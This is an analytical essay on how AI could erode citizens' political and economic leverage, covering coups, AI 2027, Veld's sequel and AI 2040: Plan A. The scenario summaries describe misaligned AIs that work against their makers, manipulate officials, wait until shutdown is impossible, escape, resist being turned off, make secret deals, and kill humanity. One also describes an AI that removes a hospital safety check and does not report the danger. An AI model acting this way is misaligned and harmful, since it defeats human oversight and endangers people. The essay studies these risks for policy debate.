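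More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but very few happened in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Automation would replace those soldiers, so this record is little evidence of how safe a democracy with a robot army would be. Constitutional rules would still slow down an elected leader who tried to seize power. An amendment in the United States needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and senators serve for six years. But Venezuela's government bypassed its elected legislature by creating a new body and pressing the courts to accept it.

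Davidson considers a president more dangerous than a chief executive in one respect, because a president can demand loyal AI openly, without fearing that a new test will expose him five years later. In August 2025, he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up". He reasoned that success might require two steps, each with a chance of around 40%, which gives 16%, and then wondered whether to go higher because there was more than one route. Such estimates show that he takes the danger seriously, but they can't resolve a disagreement about whether others should.

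AI that refuses unlawful orders could make coups harder than they are today. Designers could test it in thousands of simulated crises, which nobody can do with human soldiers. Refusing unlawful orders need not make it lose battles, since human soldiers fight well even though most would refuse to attack their own parliament.

Deciding what such an AI should do is harder when the law is unclear. If a president and a court each accused the other of breaking the constitution, the AI would need some way to choose between them. Davidson suggests it could predict how the judges would rule if they were acting in good faith, because an AI that simply obeyed the judges would let them stage a coup of their own.

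Strict obedience to the law might also prevent changes that people later came to value. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal rebellion. If California tried to secede unlawfully but with wide public support, an automated army would follow some rule about whether to stop it. Its designers would have chosen that rule years earlier, perhaps without realising it, and protesters would have no human soldiers to persuade.

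## AI 2027 and the role it gives the public

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between companies and countries in which ordinary people lose control even if nobody plans to take it from them. In the coup stories, by contrast, a president or chief executive sets out to take power. OpenBrain, a fictional company that also appears in Kastner's story, uses AI to speed up its own research, and within about a year the AI is far beyond what its staff can follow. The public learns of most of this months late and dislikes what it sees.

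Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. He and his co-authors began work in early 2024. They kept asking what would happen next, and started again many times until they had a story they found plausible. It ended with AI killing nearly everyone. They then wrote a more hopeful ending that branches off in October 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said they tried to get the main developments right and knew many of the details were individually unlikely.

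### What people know, and when

| When | The public | OpenBrain | The government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs and creates others. In Washington, 10,000 people protest. | Releases a cheap version of its AI, Agent-1 | The Pentagon quietly starts giving OpenBrain contracts |
| January–February 2027 | Doesn't get Agent-2 | Agent-2 triples the pace of research on better algorithms | The President decides against nationalising OpenBrain for now |
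| March–June 2027 | Underestimates how fast AI is improving | Agent-3 takes over the coding, and most staff can no longer contribute | Officials agree that AGI is probably close, and tighten security |
| July–August 2027 | Gets a smaller Agent-3. Companies almost stop hiring programmers, and 60% of people disapprove of OpenBrain. | Announces AGI. Its research now runs 25 times faster than it would without AI. | Offers job training and unemployment insurance, then concentrates on beating China |
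| September–October 2027 | Learns about Agent-4 from a leak | Finds signs that Agent-4 is working against its makers | Sets up a committee to run OpenBrain jointly with the company |

At the start of 2027, about 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 in government have official access to the facts about Agent-2. Chinese spies also know about Agent-2, and they steal it in February. Congress knows little about it, but OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because it thinks only the executive branch could stop the company. AI 2027 argues that Congress and the courts would be too slow and too deferential to the President.

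The secrecy also hides the threat to jobs. In May, officials wonder whether AGI will cause an economic crisis, but they have some time because OpenBrain hasn't released its best systems. By October, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created new ones, so unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year and is still within its normal range. Agent-4 is by then better at AI research than any human and does a year's worth of algorithmic research every week inside OpenBrain, while nearly everyone who wants a job still has one.

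Citizens therefore still have most of their economic leverage in the months when it would matter most. A general strike in the summer of 2027 would be very expensive, but none takes place in either ending. People have no clear reason to call one, because they are worried about the AI they can buy and have never heard of the one that the important decisions concern.

OpenBrain's own researchers are the first people whose work stops mattering. In June they work longer and longer hours to keep up with the AI, knowing that these are the last months in which their labour counts. Yet in October the White House drops a plan to replace the chief executive after OpenBrain's employees protest, whereas the march in Washington changed nothing. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain why the employees' protest works when so little of their labour is still needed. One possible reason is that the employees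 know things the government wants to keep secret.

### Ten votes

In October 2027 someone leaks an internal memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*. Congress sends subpoenas to officials and executives, many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority, and European leaders demand a pause. The White House responds by creating an Oversight Committee of OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

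In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, two members vote differently, so the committee decides 6–4 to slow down, partly because of immense public pressure, and humanity survives. The leak and the public anger are the same in both endings, so the most citizens can do is influence a few undecided members of a committee that meets in private. They also have little time to do it, since December 2027 is, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, probably the last month of the race ending in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future.

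### The race ending

After the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while he is winning, and he does not pause. The public makes no further political demands in this ending.

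Agent-5 starts by winning over leading members of Congress, cabinet officials and military commanders. By December, they talk to it for hours a day because its advice is so good. It could perhaps stage an open coup, but it waits because people might still manage to switch it off.

The public gets access to Agent-5 in 2028, and many people then lose their jobs. But copies of Agent-5 in government manage the change so skilfully that people are happy about it. The economy and tax revenues grow extremely fast, and politicians who take Agent-5's advice are generous to people out of work. Some displaced workers earn huge salaries building robot factories, where Agent-5 tells them through their phones and glasses how to install each part. Agent-5 still needs people to do this physical work, so the workers briefly have a lot of bargaining power, but they have no reason to use it. By the end of the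 year, the new factories make a million robots a month.

In the AI 2027 scenario, most people by 2029 live on a luxurious basic income or hold jobs in name only. Those who warn about AI sound like conspiracy theorists, and every week without a disaster makes them less convincing. That year the United States and China end their arms race by publicly replacing their AIs with a joint successor. The successor is supposed to serve both countries but inherits the goals of the misaligned AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

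*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes some of the same politics without human extinction. As people come to depend on AI, they notice more of what they would lose by restraining it, and medical breakthroughs or AI companions may make them want more AI. Job losses could turn them against it, but in AI 2027's race ending, Agent-5 removes that source of opposition by making unemployment pleasant.

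The least convincing part of the story may be that the public stays cheerful in 2028 while most people lose their jobs. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that events would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. An ordinary lobbyist could plausibly win over a committee that already wants to believe everything is fine, but none has ever kept a whole country cheerful through job losses on that scale. The events of 2028 therefore depend on Agent-5 being extraordinarily good at government.

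The presidential election of November 2028 doesn't appear in this ending. The public would vote almost a year after its last real chance to keep control, and would probably have to choose between politicians advised by the same AI.

### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, researchers isolate copies of Agent-4, catch them contradicting one another and shut the system down. OpenBrain then builds a series of safer systems whose reasoning people can read, at least at first. The public remains angry but can't agree on what it wants. Some people want to shut AI down completely, while others want to race faster or make AI open to everyone. Congress sends a few payments to displaced workers, like those it made during the COVID pandemic.

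Power becomes more concentrated during the slowdown. In November 2027, the President has OpenBrain's five main American rivals sell it most of their computing power under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. The Oversight Committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The AI puts the committee's formal orders above those of any single member, and all the members can read each other's conversations with it. A few of them think about taking over the world but fear their allies would betray them.

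In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and obeys this committee. Control by ten or twenty people who watch one another is much safer than control by the lone chief executive in Kastner's coup story. But voters chose few of the committee's members and can remove even fewer.

The 2028 election still matters in this ending, though less than it appears to. In March, AI is voters' top concern and most of them want it to stop, but no candidate offers that. They all promise some mix of beating China and staying safe, along with help for people who lose their jobs. The election is fair because the committee chooses to let both main parties use its AI for campaign advice on equal terms. It does this partly out of idealism and partly because someone might tell the press if it didn't.

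Even then, voters lack important information. In May, OpenBrain releases a small version of its superintelligence with secret instructions to make the public feel better about AI. In July, the United States and China announce a peace treaty. It conceals a second agreement, in which the American and Chinese AIs divide up outer space. Only the White House learns of this agreement, from its AI. The Vice President is far behind in March but leads by five points in September, largely because of the treaty. When people at public meetings ask him who controls the AI, he mentions a group of experts, and most people accept this. His opponent wants Congress to take control, so voters have a choice on the most important issue of the campaign, and they elect the Vice President.

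Both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses their job, and by 2029 everyone has enough money, although the gap between rich and poor is enormous. But as Acemoglu and Robinson pointed out, a ruler can stop payments once the danger of revolt has passed. That danger would be small in *AI 2027*, because the government has superintelligent surveillance and gets nearly all its revenue from AI companies. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the country to a poor state with huge oil fields, and refer readers to *The Intelligence Curse*.

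AI 2027 argues in an appendix that as people realise how much power the Oversight Committee has, they will demand it back, and the committee will have to give it up or use its AI to end democracy. If the committee is united, Congress can do very little, because the committee's AI runs much of the army, the economy and the government. If it is divided, some members might take their case to Congress, and power could gradually return to the public. AI 2027 treats both outcomes as plausible. It suggests that the members would probably have settled the matter among themselves in 2028, and that outsiders might not know the result even by 2030. Americans could then vote in 2032 without knowing whether their votes still counted.

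Even this ending relies on luck. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors tried to write a version in which the world slowed down for much longer, but found its international politics hard to believe. They considered the race ending more likely. They don't recommend either path. In July 2026 they published the path they do recommend, AI 2040: Plan A.

### The 4% forecast

The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. AI 2027 predicted that only 4% would name AI in 2027. The host of AI Explained, a YouTube channel, thought this underestimated how angry people would be about AI that could hack computers on its own.

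AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, published a few weeks after the scenario, defended the 4% number by arguing that AI's most frightening abilities would stay secret and that the Gallup figure barely moves even for problems that worry many people. Climate change had scored 1% the month before, so AI at 4% would be four times as prominent.

That is a reasonable defence of 4% for most of the year, but the scenario gives 20% after the leak in October 2027. The two numbers are consistent if the lower one describes the months when OpenBrain's secret is safe, although the blog post doesn't say so. On that reading, AI 2027 implies that people will care about AI mainly when someone tells them what is going on, which would make whistleblowers very important.

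AI can be unpopular without becoming a major political issue. In July 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain has a net approval rating of −35%, yet the government suffers little political damage for supporting the company. Real voters show a similar pattern. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a June 2026 poll in which 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put it among their top two issues.

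If anything, *AI 2027* overestimated public concern. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls the forecast for the Gallup measure the group's "biggest predictive error" so far, because the survey result has hardly changed. The group thinks AI has become much more prominent in other ways and wonders whether it chose the wrong measure. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, a question on a forecasting website, has an average answer of 11.7% for January 2028.

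### Would people really do so little?

Critics disagree about whether the public in *AI 2027* is too passive or too active. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, expects people not to take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced systems, and thinks AI companies will be more popular than in the story. The authors answered that OpenAI's net approval was already −24 in spring 2025 and would fall further as people lost their jobs.

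Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks progress will slow as AI becomes more important. Companies will need more of their computing power to serve customers, which leaves less for research, and the public will turn against them. The AI 2027 team replies that in its scenario most of the progress happens before the public gets the technology. Leicht doubts that companies could keep it to themselves. They need vast investment and friendly governments, and he thinks investors and governments will both want to see AI succeed in the real world first. The team answers that the intelligence explosion takes only about a year and that private demonstrations would satisfy investors for that long. The team cites Safe Superintelligence, a company worth $30 billion that had never released a product.

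If Leicht is right, citizens have leverage as customers and would learn about powerful AI in time to object to it. AI 2027's answer is good if the secrecy lasts one year, but much weaker if it lasts three or four, because a company that buys more computing power every year will eventually need customers to pay for it.

Another critic, Yitzi, wrote an alternative timeline in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion until the 2030s. The authors accept that this could happen. They suggest imagining that a crash, a war and serious unrest each have a 30% chance. None of them belongs in a story made up of likely events, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is

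1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

On AXRP, Lifland makes a similar point about unlikely events. If something dramatic has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely event will never include it, yet it is slightly more likely than not to happen within two years. The public stays quiet in *AI 2027* partly because of how the story was written, so the scenario is not a confident forecast that people will stay quiet.

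Still, anger alone might not be enough. In the slowdown ending, people are very angry but have no common demand, so politicians can respond with payments and tough speeches. A union or party that had settled on one demand before the leak might do much better in October 2027, but AI 2027 doesn't include one.

### Three close rivals

In the original story, OpenBrain has a comfortable lead over its American competitors. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Steven Veld gives it two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only a month behind. He also has Agent-4 fight back when people try to shut it down.

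The rivals need money, so all three companies sell their AI sooner. In May and June 2027, they release systems that can do a large share of remote jobs, and unemployment jumps. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's AI to update the software that dispenses drugs. The AI removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients in intensive care die. The company's logs show that the AI had identified the danger but didn't report it. People protest in several states. Congress passes a law that requires companies to hand over their best models to the Department of Energy for national security testing and provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. In the original story, none of this happens by June.

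People also learn more about Agent-4 after the leak, when the government gets Agent-4 and Elaris's AI to test each other and publishes an edited version of the results. The President then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. Veld concludes that releasing powerful AI early alerts society, which makes it less likely that a few people will seize power or that everyone will lose control.

But the public's influence doesn't last long. In November the President merges most of OpenBrain's computing power into Elaris and sets up another Oversight Committee. Agent-4, which has already escaped, persuades more than a dozen governments to use it, and by December several countries are threatening war. The three main AIs then make a secret deal that gives the American side a quarter of outer space and the other two the rest. The world hears only about an arms control treaty. To enforce it, governments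 subject people to stifling surveillance and shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing, which throws the economy into disarray.

Veld's story is an imperfect test of the effect of rivalry because he also made the government in it somewhat more competent and alignment slightly easier. He admits he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. Some of the story's good outcomes may come from these assumptions. One reader also doubted that four deaths in a hospital would change anything, and guessed it would take about 10,000. The reader thought a smaller accident would be in the news for a day before people moved on.

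The reader may be right about the deaths, but the job losses are harder to dismiss. Rivalry could give people more say by letting them feel the effects of AI while Congress can still act. They would have to use that time to get lasting rules, because the government merges Veld's companies after less than a year of rivalry.

### When it might happen

The *AI 2027* authors called 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, or close to it, but thought a later date was more likely than not. Many newspapers still treated the scenario as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which the authors gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. Kokotajlo's was 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025 and had moved to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's went from 2031 to early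 2035.

Their forecasts then moved closer again. By July 2026, their median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. This milestone should come before AI that matches top experts at everything, so it can't be compared directly with the dates above. In August they judged that the world was moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the speed in the story. At 75% of the story's speed, AI could replace a leading company's programmers by mid-2027.

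The August update also made clear that these dates assume AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no delay from new laws or government intervention. The dates are therefore not evidence of whether voters could slow AI down.

A short delay could still matter to American voters. In *AI 2027*, the committee makes its choice in October 2027, almost a year after one national election and more than a year before the next. If AI research instead became fully automated at the end of 2028, a presidential election would take place a few weeks earlier. Voters could then demand to know who would control the AI before that was decided, but only if someone had told them how close full automation was.

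## AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is the most detailed account of citizens losing their economic leverage but keeping political power. Like *AI 2027*, it has dated events and long supplements, but it is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if nobody had acted, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

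Daniel Kokotajlo's group puts the chance that governments will carry out Plan A, or something like it, at between 5 and 20%. He gave these figures in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded that month. He added that a world that did follow the plan would still face roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compared to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He told Lawfare that the group presents its policies as a story because many ambitious plans prove unworkable once someone works out what carrying them out would involve.

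AI is the main issue in the story's 2028 presidential election. The winner could let the companies race, slow them by a few months while staying ahead of China, sabotage Chinese AI to gain more time, or stop new AI development (Plan S, for "shut it all down"). Plan A is instead a deal with China that lets AI keep improving at a controlled speed.

### Four principles

The first principle is to gain time. Governments ban intelligence explosions, so AI improves at about the pace of the past couple of decades. This protects the public mainly because a company that is six months ahead has a much smaller advantage when AI improves slowly. The slower pace also allows two more presidential elections before most jobs disappear.

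Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much better for the world if they automated them last. Automating research first is how OpenBrain gets so far ahead of the public in *AI 2027*. If companies automated other jobs first, many people would lose economic leverage earlier, but they would know what was happening while humans were still needed to build the next AI. One of the group's interim proposals would push companies in this direction by requiring them to use perhaps 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and development.

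The second principle is total research transparency. Companies publish what happens in the data centres where they train AI, including the methods they use and the values they try to instil. Customers' conversations stay private, and the companies don't give away the finished models. Kokotajlo compares this transparency to listing the ingredients on food. He cites an experiment in which Claude was more likely to recommend a better-paid job if the employer was Anthropic, its developer, than if it was OpenAI. If the training records were public, outsiders could investigate whether Anthropic had introduced the bias on purpose.

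Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough, but he doesn't trust auditors that much because companies or governments might corrupt them. If the government alone could inspect the training, nobody outside it could check whether the president had secretly ordered that the AI be trained to be loyal to him.

Broad diffusion, the third principle, means that several companies in several countries have AI of about the same quality, so no single person commands an unrivalled army of machines. This results mostly from the first two principles, since rivals can catch up with a leader that moves slowly and publishes its methods. Under the deal, the United States gives up its lead in algorithms but keeps its lead in computing power.

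The fourth principle is to make progress reversible. Companies keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that this could create a fast intelligence explosion that would not otherwise have happened. *AI 2040: Plan A* addresses the risk by letting each side destroy the other's new data centres. The data centres might have remote off-switches, or the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where a rival could disable them without attacking American or Chinese soil.

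This protects citizens less directly than the other three. It is meant to stop a failed deal from leaving them worse off than no deal. It also gives governments more reason to keep the deal the longer it lasts, because they would lose more of their economy by breaking it. But ordinary people's incomes would then depend on machines that a foreign government could switch off.

### From the deal to the dividend

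The two countries make their deal in 2029. They begin by finding the chips, most of which sit in data centres too big to hide. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, reports an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of them. A secret project that used the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. AI development stops for about six months while engineers install monitoring equipment, and most other major countries join later. Each government regulates its own companies, without a global regulator, but can see what the others allow and complains if it is alarmed.

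Even with the slowdown, by 2033 the economy is growing by about 85% a year, and 60 million AI agents, working around the clock at 20 times human speed, are equivalent to well over a billion people. In the mid-2030s, governments pause AI at the level of top human experts, but companies can still make more copies of it and put it into robots. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work.

Governments worry that such rapid growth will be destabilising, so they hold it to about one doubling a year by limiting the number of new chips and robots and requiring companies to buy a permit for each. Companies pay a great deal for permits because each extra robot earns its owner a lot of money. The US government distributes most of the fees to American adults as a citizen's dividend, and sends a smaller payment to adults in other countries except China, which is having a similar boom. Benzinga's *Could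 AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes amounts from the scenario that differ from Alexander's, perhaps partly because he adjusts his for a steep fall in prices.

| Yearly payment per person | At first | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, as quoted by Benzinga | $45,000 (2032) | $1 million | $10 million |
| Americans, according to Alexander | $25,000 (2033) | $1.6 million | not given |
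| Adults outside the US and China, as quoted by Benzinga | $1,200 | $10,000 | not given |

On Benzinga's figures, the dividend grows about 22-fold between 2032 and 2035. An economy that doubles every year grows eightfold in that time, so citizens' share of output would have to almost triple. Over the following five years, the dividend grows tenfold. If the economy kept growing at the maximum rate, doubling every year, it would grow 32-fold, and citizens' share would fall by more than two-thirds while each of them became ten times richer. That would be relative disempowerment, though few people might notice or mind.

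Plan A also calls for voters to be much better informed than they are now. Today's AI forecasting tools develop into advisers that voters, politicians and journalists use to work out what a policy would do. According to Alexander, the hope is that these advisers will persuade the country that it needs measures like the dividend, by showing that the alternative is mass poverty or rule by a few technology owners. The United States and China could also agree not to build AI that is extremely good at persuasion. Reliable lie detectors appear in the mid-2030s, and voters press politicians to take tests about what they have done and plan to do. Kokotajlo accepts that lie detectors could instead help powerful people find and remove potential whistleblowers. He prefers to let many companies sell them, because a ban might leave them only with governments that had built them in secret.

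The last step comes around 2040, when researchers are confident they have solved alignment. Governments then give AI what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer, the final say over things like nuclear weapons. People keep the policy layer, so the American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions. If someone attempted a coup, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse to help. An intelligence explosion follows soon after in the story, though Alexander says this is for narrative convenience and the AI could wait until 2100 if it needed to.

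### What would make the state keep paying?

By 2037 in the scenario, the American government is funded largely by fees from AI companies and has little need for its citizens' work. It resembles Beblawi's rentier state, except that the revenue is domestic. Kokotajlo acknowledged the danger when he told 80,000 Hours that governments would have much less reason to care about people who are "just mouths to feed".

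In 2035 an adult in Peru receives a payment worth 1% of an American's, although the American economy needs almost nobody's work in either country. Patriotism may explain part of the gap, but the most obvious difference is that Americans can vote the government out. Kokotajlo describes the gap as a prediction of how governments would behave, and would like the payments to become equal in the long run. If his prediction is right, people who must rely on a government's goodwill get about a hundredth of what voters get, so Americans' dividend is safe only while they can still vote the government out.

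Competition between AI suppliers would help to keep elections honest, because a president would find it harder to rig one if no single company's AI ran the army, the news and the civil service. But competing companies have no particular reason to defend the dividend, which comes out of their own fees, and they might even join forces to reduce it. Kokotajlo himself says that avoiding a monopoly isn't enough, because a dozen chief executives and three presidents could still reach an understanding.

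Transparency is meant to prevent hidden loyalties, which are much harder to create if the public can see how companies train their AI. It does less against a leader who seeks power openly. When asked, Kokotajlo said transparency would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator. Citizens could watch such a president at work, but if they can no longer strike and the army no longer needs them as soldiers, they would need a court, an election or a rival AI to stop him.

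The timing of the reforms is a stronger safeguard. Voters get the deal in 2029, while nearly everyone still has a job, and the dividend three or four years later, when many people could still strike. By the time only 8% have paid work, most of the electorate lives on the dividend, and a party that proposed to abolish it would lose badly in an honest election. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory supports this timing, but it also implies that a payment is a weaker guarantee than a vote, because a legislature can reduce a payment a little at a time, for instance by letting it grow more slowly than the economy.

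The dividend also gives citizens money to spend, which Kokotajlo thinks would spread economic power. Companies would want their business, but citizens would have little leverage over the government, which can stop the payments. Epoch AI argues that owning shares, directly or through a public fund, would give people more control than an income alone.

AI that refuses to take part in coups would be the most direct replacement for the conscripts who once disobeyed their officers. But in Plan A it takes on that role only in 2040, three or four years after most Americans have stopped working. Until then, the plan relies on competition, transparency and whatever human soldiers and officials remain. The AI also wouldn't stop a properly elected government from cutting the dividend, since that would be a policy, not a coup. Alexander expects each country to give its AI its own values or leave the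 choice to companies and individuals. If China's leaders chose the values, the AI guarding its weapons might protect the Communist Party from its people as reliably as it protected the country from a rogue general. If the public came to regret handing over the weapons, it would apparently have to ask the AI to give them back.

The group has tested parts of the plan in war games. Kokotajlo says that the ten or so games that began with a US-China agreement in principle went much better on average than about ninety others. In those others, the public was usually very angry but rarely achieved much. He also recalls a game in which researchers had aligned the AI, but the US president became a dictator anyway and then divided the world with Xi Jinping. Other countries and many Americans tried to stop him, without much success as far as Kokotajlo remembers. Players invent their moves, so the game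 is weak evidence about how likely such an outcome is, but it suggests that people who know the plan well can imagine a president getting past its safeguards.

### Objections

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists ten common criticisms of the plan, starting with "America would never do it" and "China would never do it." He replies to both that people who believe this should work on an alternative. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't make either government more likely to agree to the deal.

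Kokotajlo replies that governments can change their minds quickly. He says the Trump administration had opposed all AI regulation and then ordered a halt to the deployment of a Claude model because it feared that users could get around the model's safeguards. In several war games, the United States and China agreed to unplug most of their data centres after an AI escaped, though usually too late. China also has a selfish reason to accept the offer, because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to losing. Kokotajlo now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to do the same, which would make the offer more credible and bring some benefits at once.

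The reply is better on China than on American voters. Plan A needs AI to dominate the 2028 election, but the AI Futures Project has so far greatly overestimated how many Americans would name AI as the country's top problem. The AI advisers can't supply the missing political will, because they become good enough only after the deal. Even then, they might not supply it if people prefer advisers who agree with them, as users' ratings of conversations with Claude suggest they do.

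A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the group had overlooked an obvious possibility, that the government might take over the AI companies. The reader argued that the companies are unpopular, that the president could use the Defense Production Act, and that candidates competing to sound tough on AI would be drawn to the simplest proposal. The reader also doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

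This is a serious problem for a plan that depends on several competing suppliers. It looks worse given the group's own earlier stories, *AI 2027* and Veld's sequel, in which the president responds to danger by concentrating computing power in one company. A nationalised AI industry could still publish its research, and other countries' companies could still compete with it. But Americans would then rely on a single employer of AI, the government, which would also command the army and pay their dividend. Kokotajlo's general answer is that Plan A deliberately avoids monopolies. This explains why he would oppose a takeover, but not how voters would be persuaded to reject one.

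Other critics attack the economics. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument weak even if one accepts the technological one, and asks how this affects the policies that rest on it. Mowshowitz also considers the projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work with much slower growth. Slower growth would give citizens a smaller dividend, but employers would probably also need them for longer.

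Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique drafts of the plan, calls its approach selective optimism. He objects that readers can't easily tell which events are recommendations and which are there for realism. Kokotajlo admits that the group could have made this clearer. He says the main proposals are recommendations and nearly everything else is a prediction of what would follow from them. Mowshowitz defends the mixture, arguing that any story has to choose one path and that having no concrete scenarios would be worse.

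Alexander says that America "makes only good choices" in the story, while other countries behave as they naturally would, and he calls the prosperous middle of the scenario a pleasant fantasy. The American government keeps paying its citizens the dividend throughout the 2030s, but this isn't evidence that a real government would. *AI 2040: Plan A* assumes good government at the point where *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that it will fail.

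Ngo would also like a slower handover to AI, and some critics want to stop AI development altogether. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. But he doubts it would work as written, because he thinks people and AI working together on alignment would probably reach wrong answers. He hopes attempting it would produce enough evidence to convince leaders to switch to Plan S.

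A halt would also protect citizens' leverage better than Plan A, at least while it lasted. Existing AI would still change many jobs, but employers and armies would continue to need people, and nobody would have to rely on a dividend. Kokotajlo concedes that Plan S may be better than Plan A at preventing a concentration of power. He prefers Plan A because a new president could cancel a halt before anyone had solved the underlying problems, but says he might change his mind if he were convinced that such agreements could last for decades.

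## Ways citizens keep or gain leverage without a treaty

Plan A and a complete halt would require the United States and China to keep a deal for years. Other writers think ordinary people could stay powerful without one, because somebody would still depend on them. Employers might need people to supervise AI or to make the decisions that AI tools can't. People might own the machines, or use AI to vote more effectively. A ruler or an owner might want to end that dependence, and some of these arrangements would be much easier to undo than others.

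### People as supervisors

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people will keep both their work and their control over AI, because societies take decades to reorganise around a new technology. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but they separate its progress into four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Faster research mainly speeds up the first step.

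Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first generating station. Owners had replaced the steam engine but kept the old layout, and the gains came only when they rebuilt around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar delays with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One tool hospitals used to detect sepsis missed two-thirds of cases. It had done well in testing partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

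In this account, employers would still need people to supervise AI. More and more jobs would consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compares office workers to crane operators, who control a machine that does the lifting. He says writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job, and the rest is working out what customers need and taking responsibility for the finished product. In a September 2026 note, he adds that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers.

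Supervisors' leverage depends on AI's reliability, which benchmark scores can hide. Narayanan describes an agent that is right 70% of the time. If it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, an employer can hand those tasks over to it completely, but if it fails at random, someone has to check everything. He and his colleagues found that leading models became far more capable over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

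But reliability doesn't have to reach 100% for employers to stop needing most of their checkers. If an AI system gets each step right with probability *r*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it completes a job of *n* steps without a mistake is

*r*ⁿ

If an AI system gets each step of a 100-step job right 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of finishing without an error. That chance rises to 90% at 99.9% reliability per step, and to 99% at 99.99%. At 99% reliability, an employer would struggle to get through a strike by the people who check the work, but at 99.99% it could probably accept the occasional mistake.

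Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control of AI, because poorly supervised AI makes too many expensive errors, and they want regulation to help. This incentive protects human supervisors' roles where the AI's owner bears the losses from its errors, as a bank does when it approves bad loans. But a secret police force may lose little by arresting a few thousand of the wrong people, so a ruler could replace human officials and informers with less reliable AI than a bank would accept.

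The essay also excludes military AI, so it leaves open whether rulers would still need soldiers. It lists mass surveillance, concentration of power and democratic backsliding among the likely dangers of normal AI, and recommends competition, open models and several regulators as protection. Those measures need laws, and slow adoption gives citizens several elections in which to get them passed while most voters still have jobs.

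### How the slow view stands after 2026

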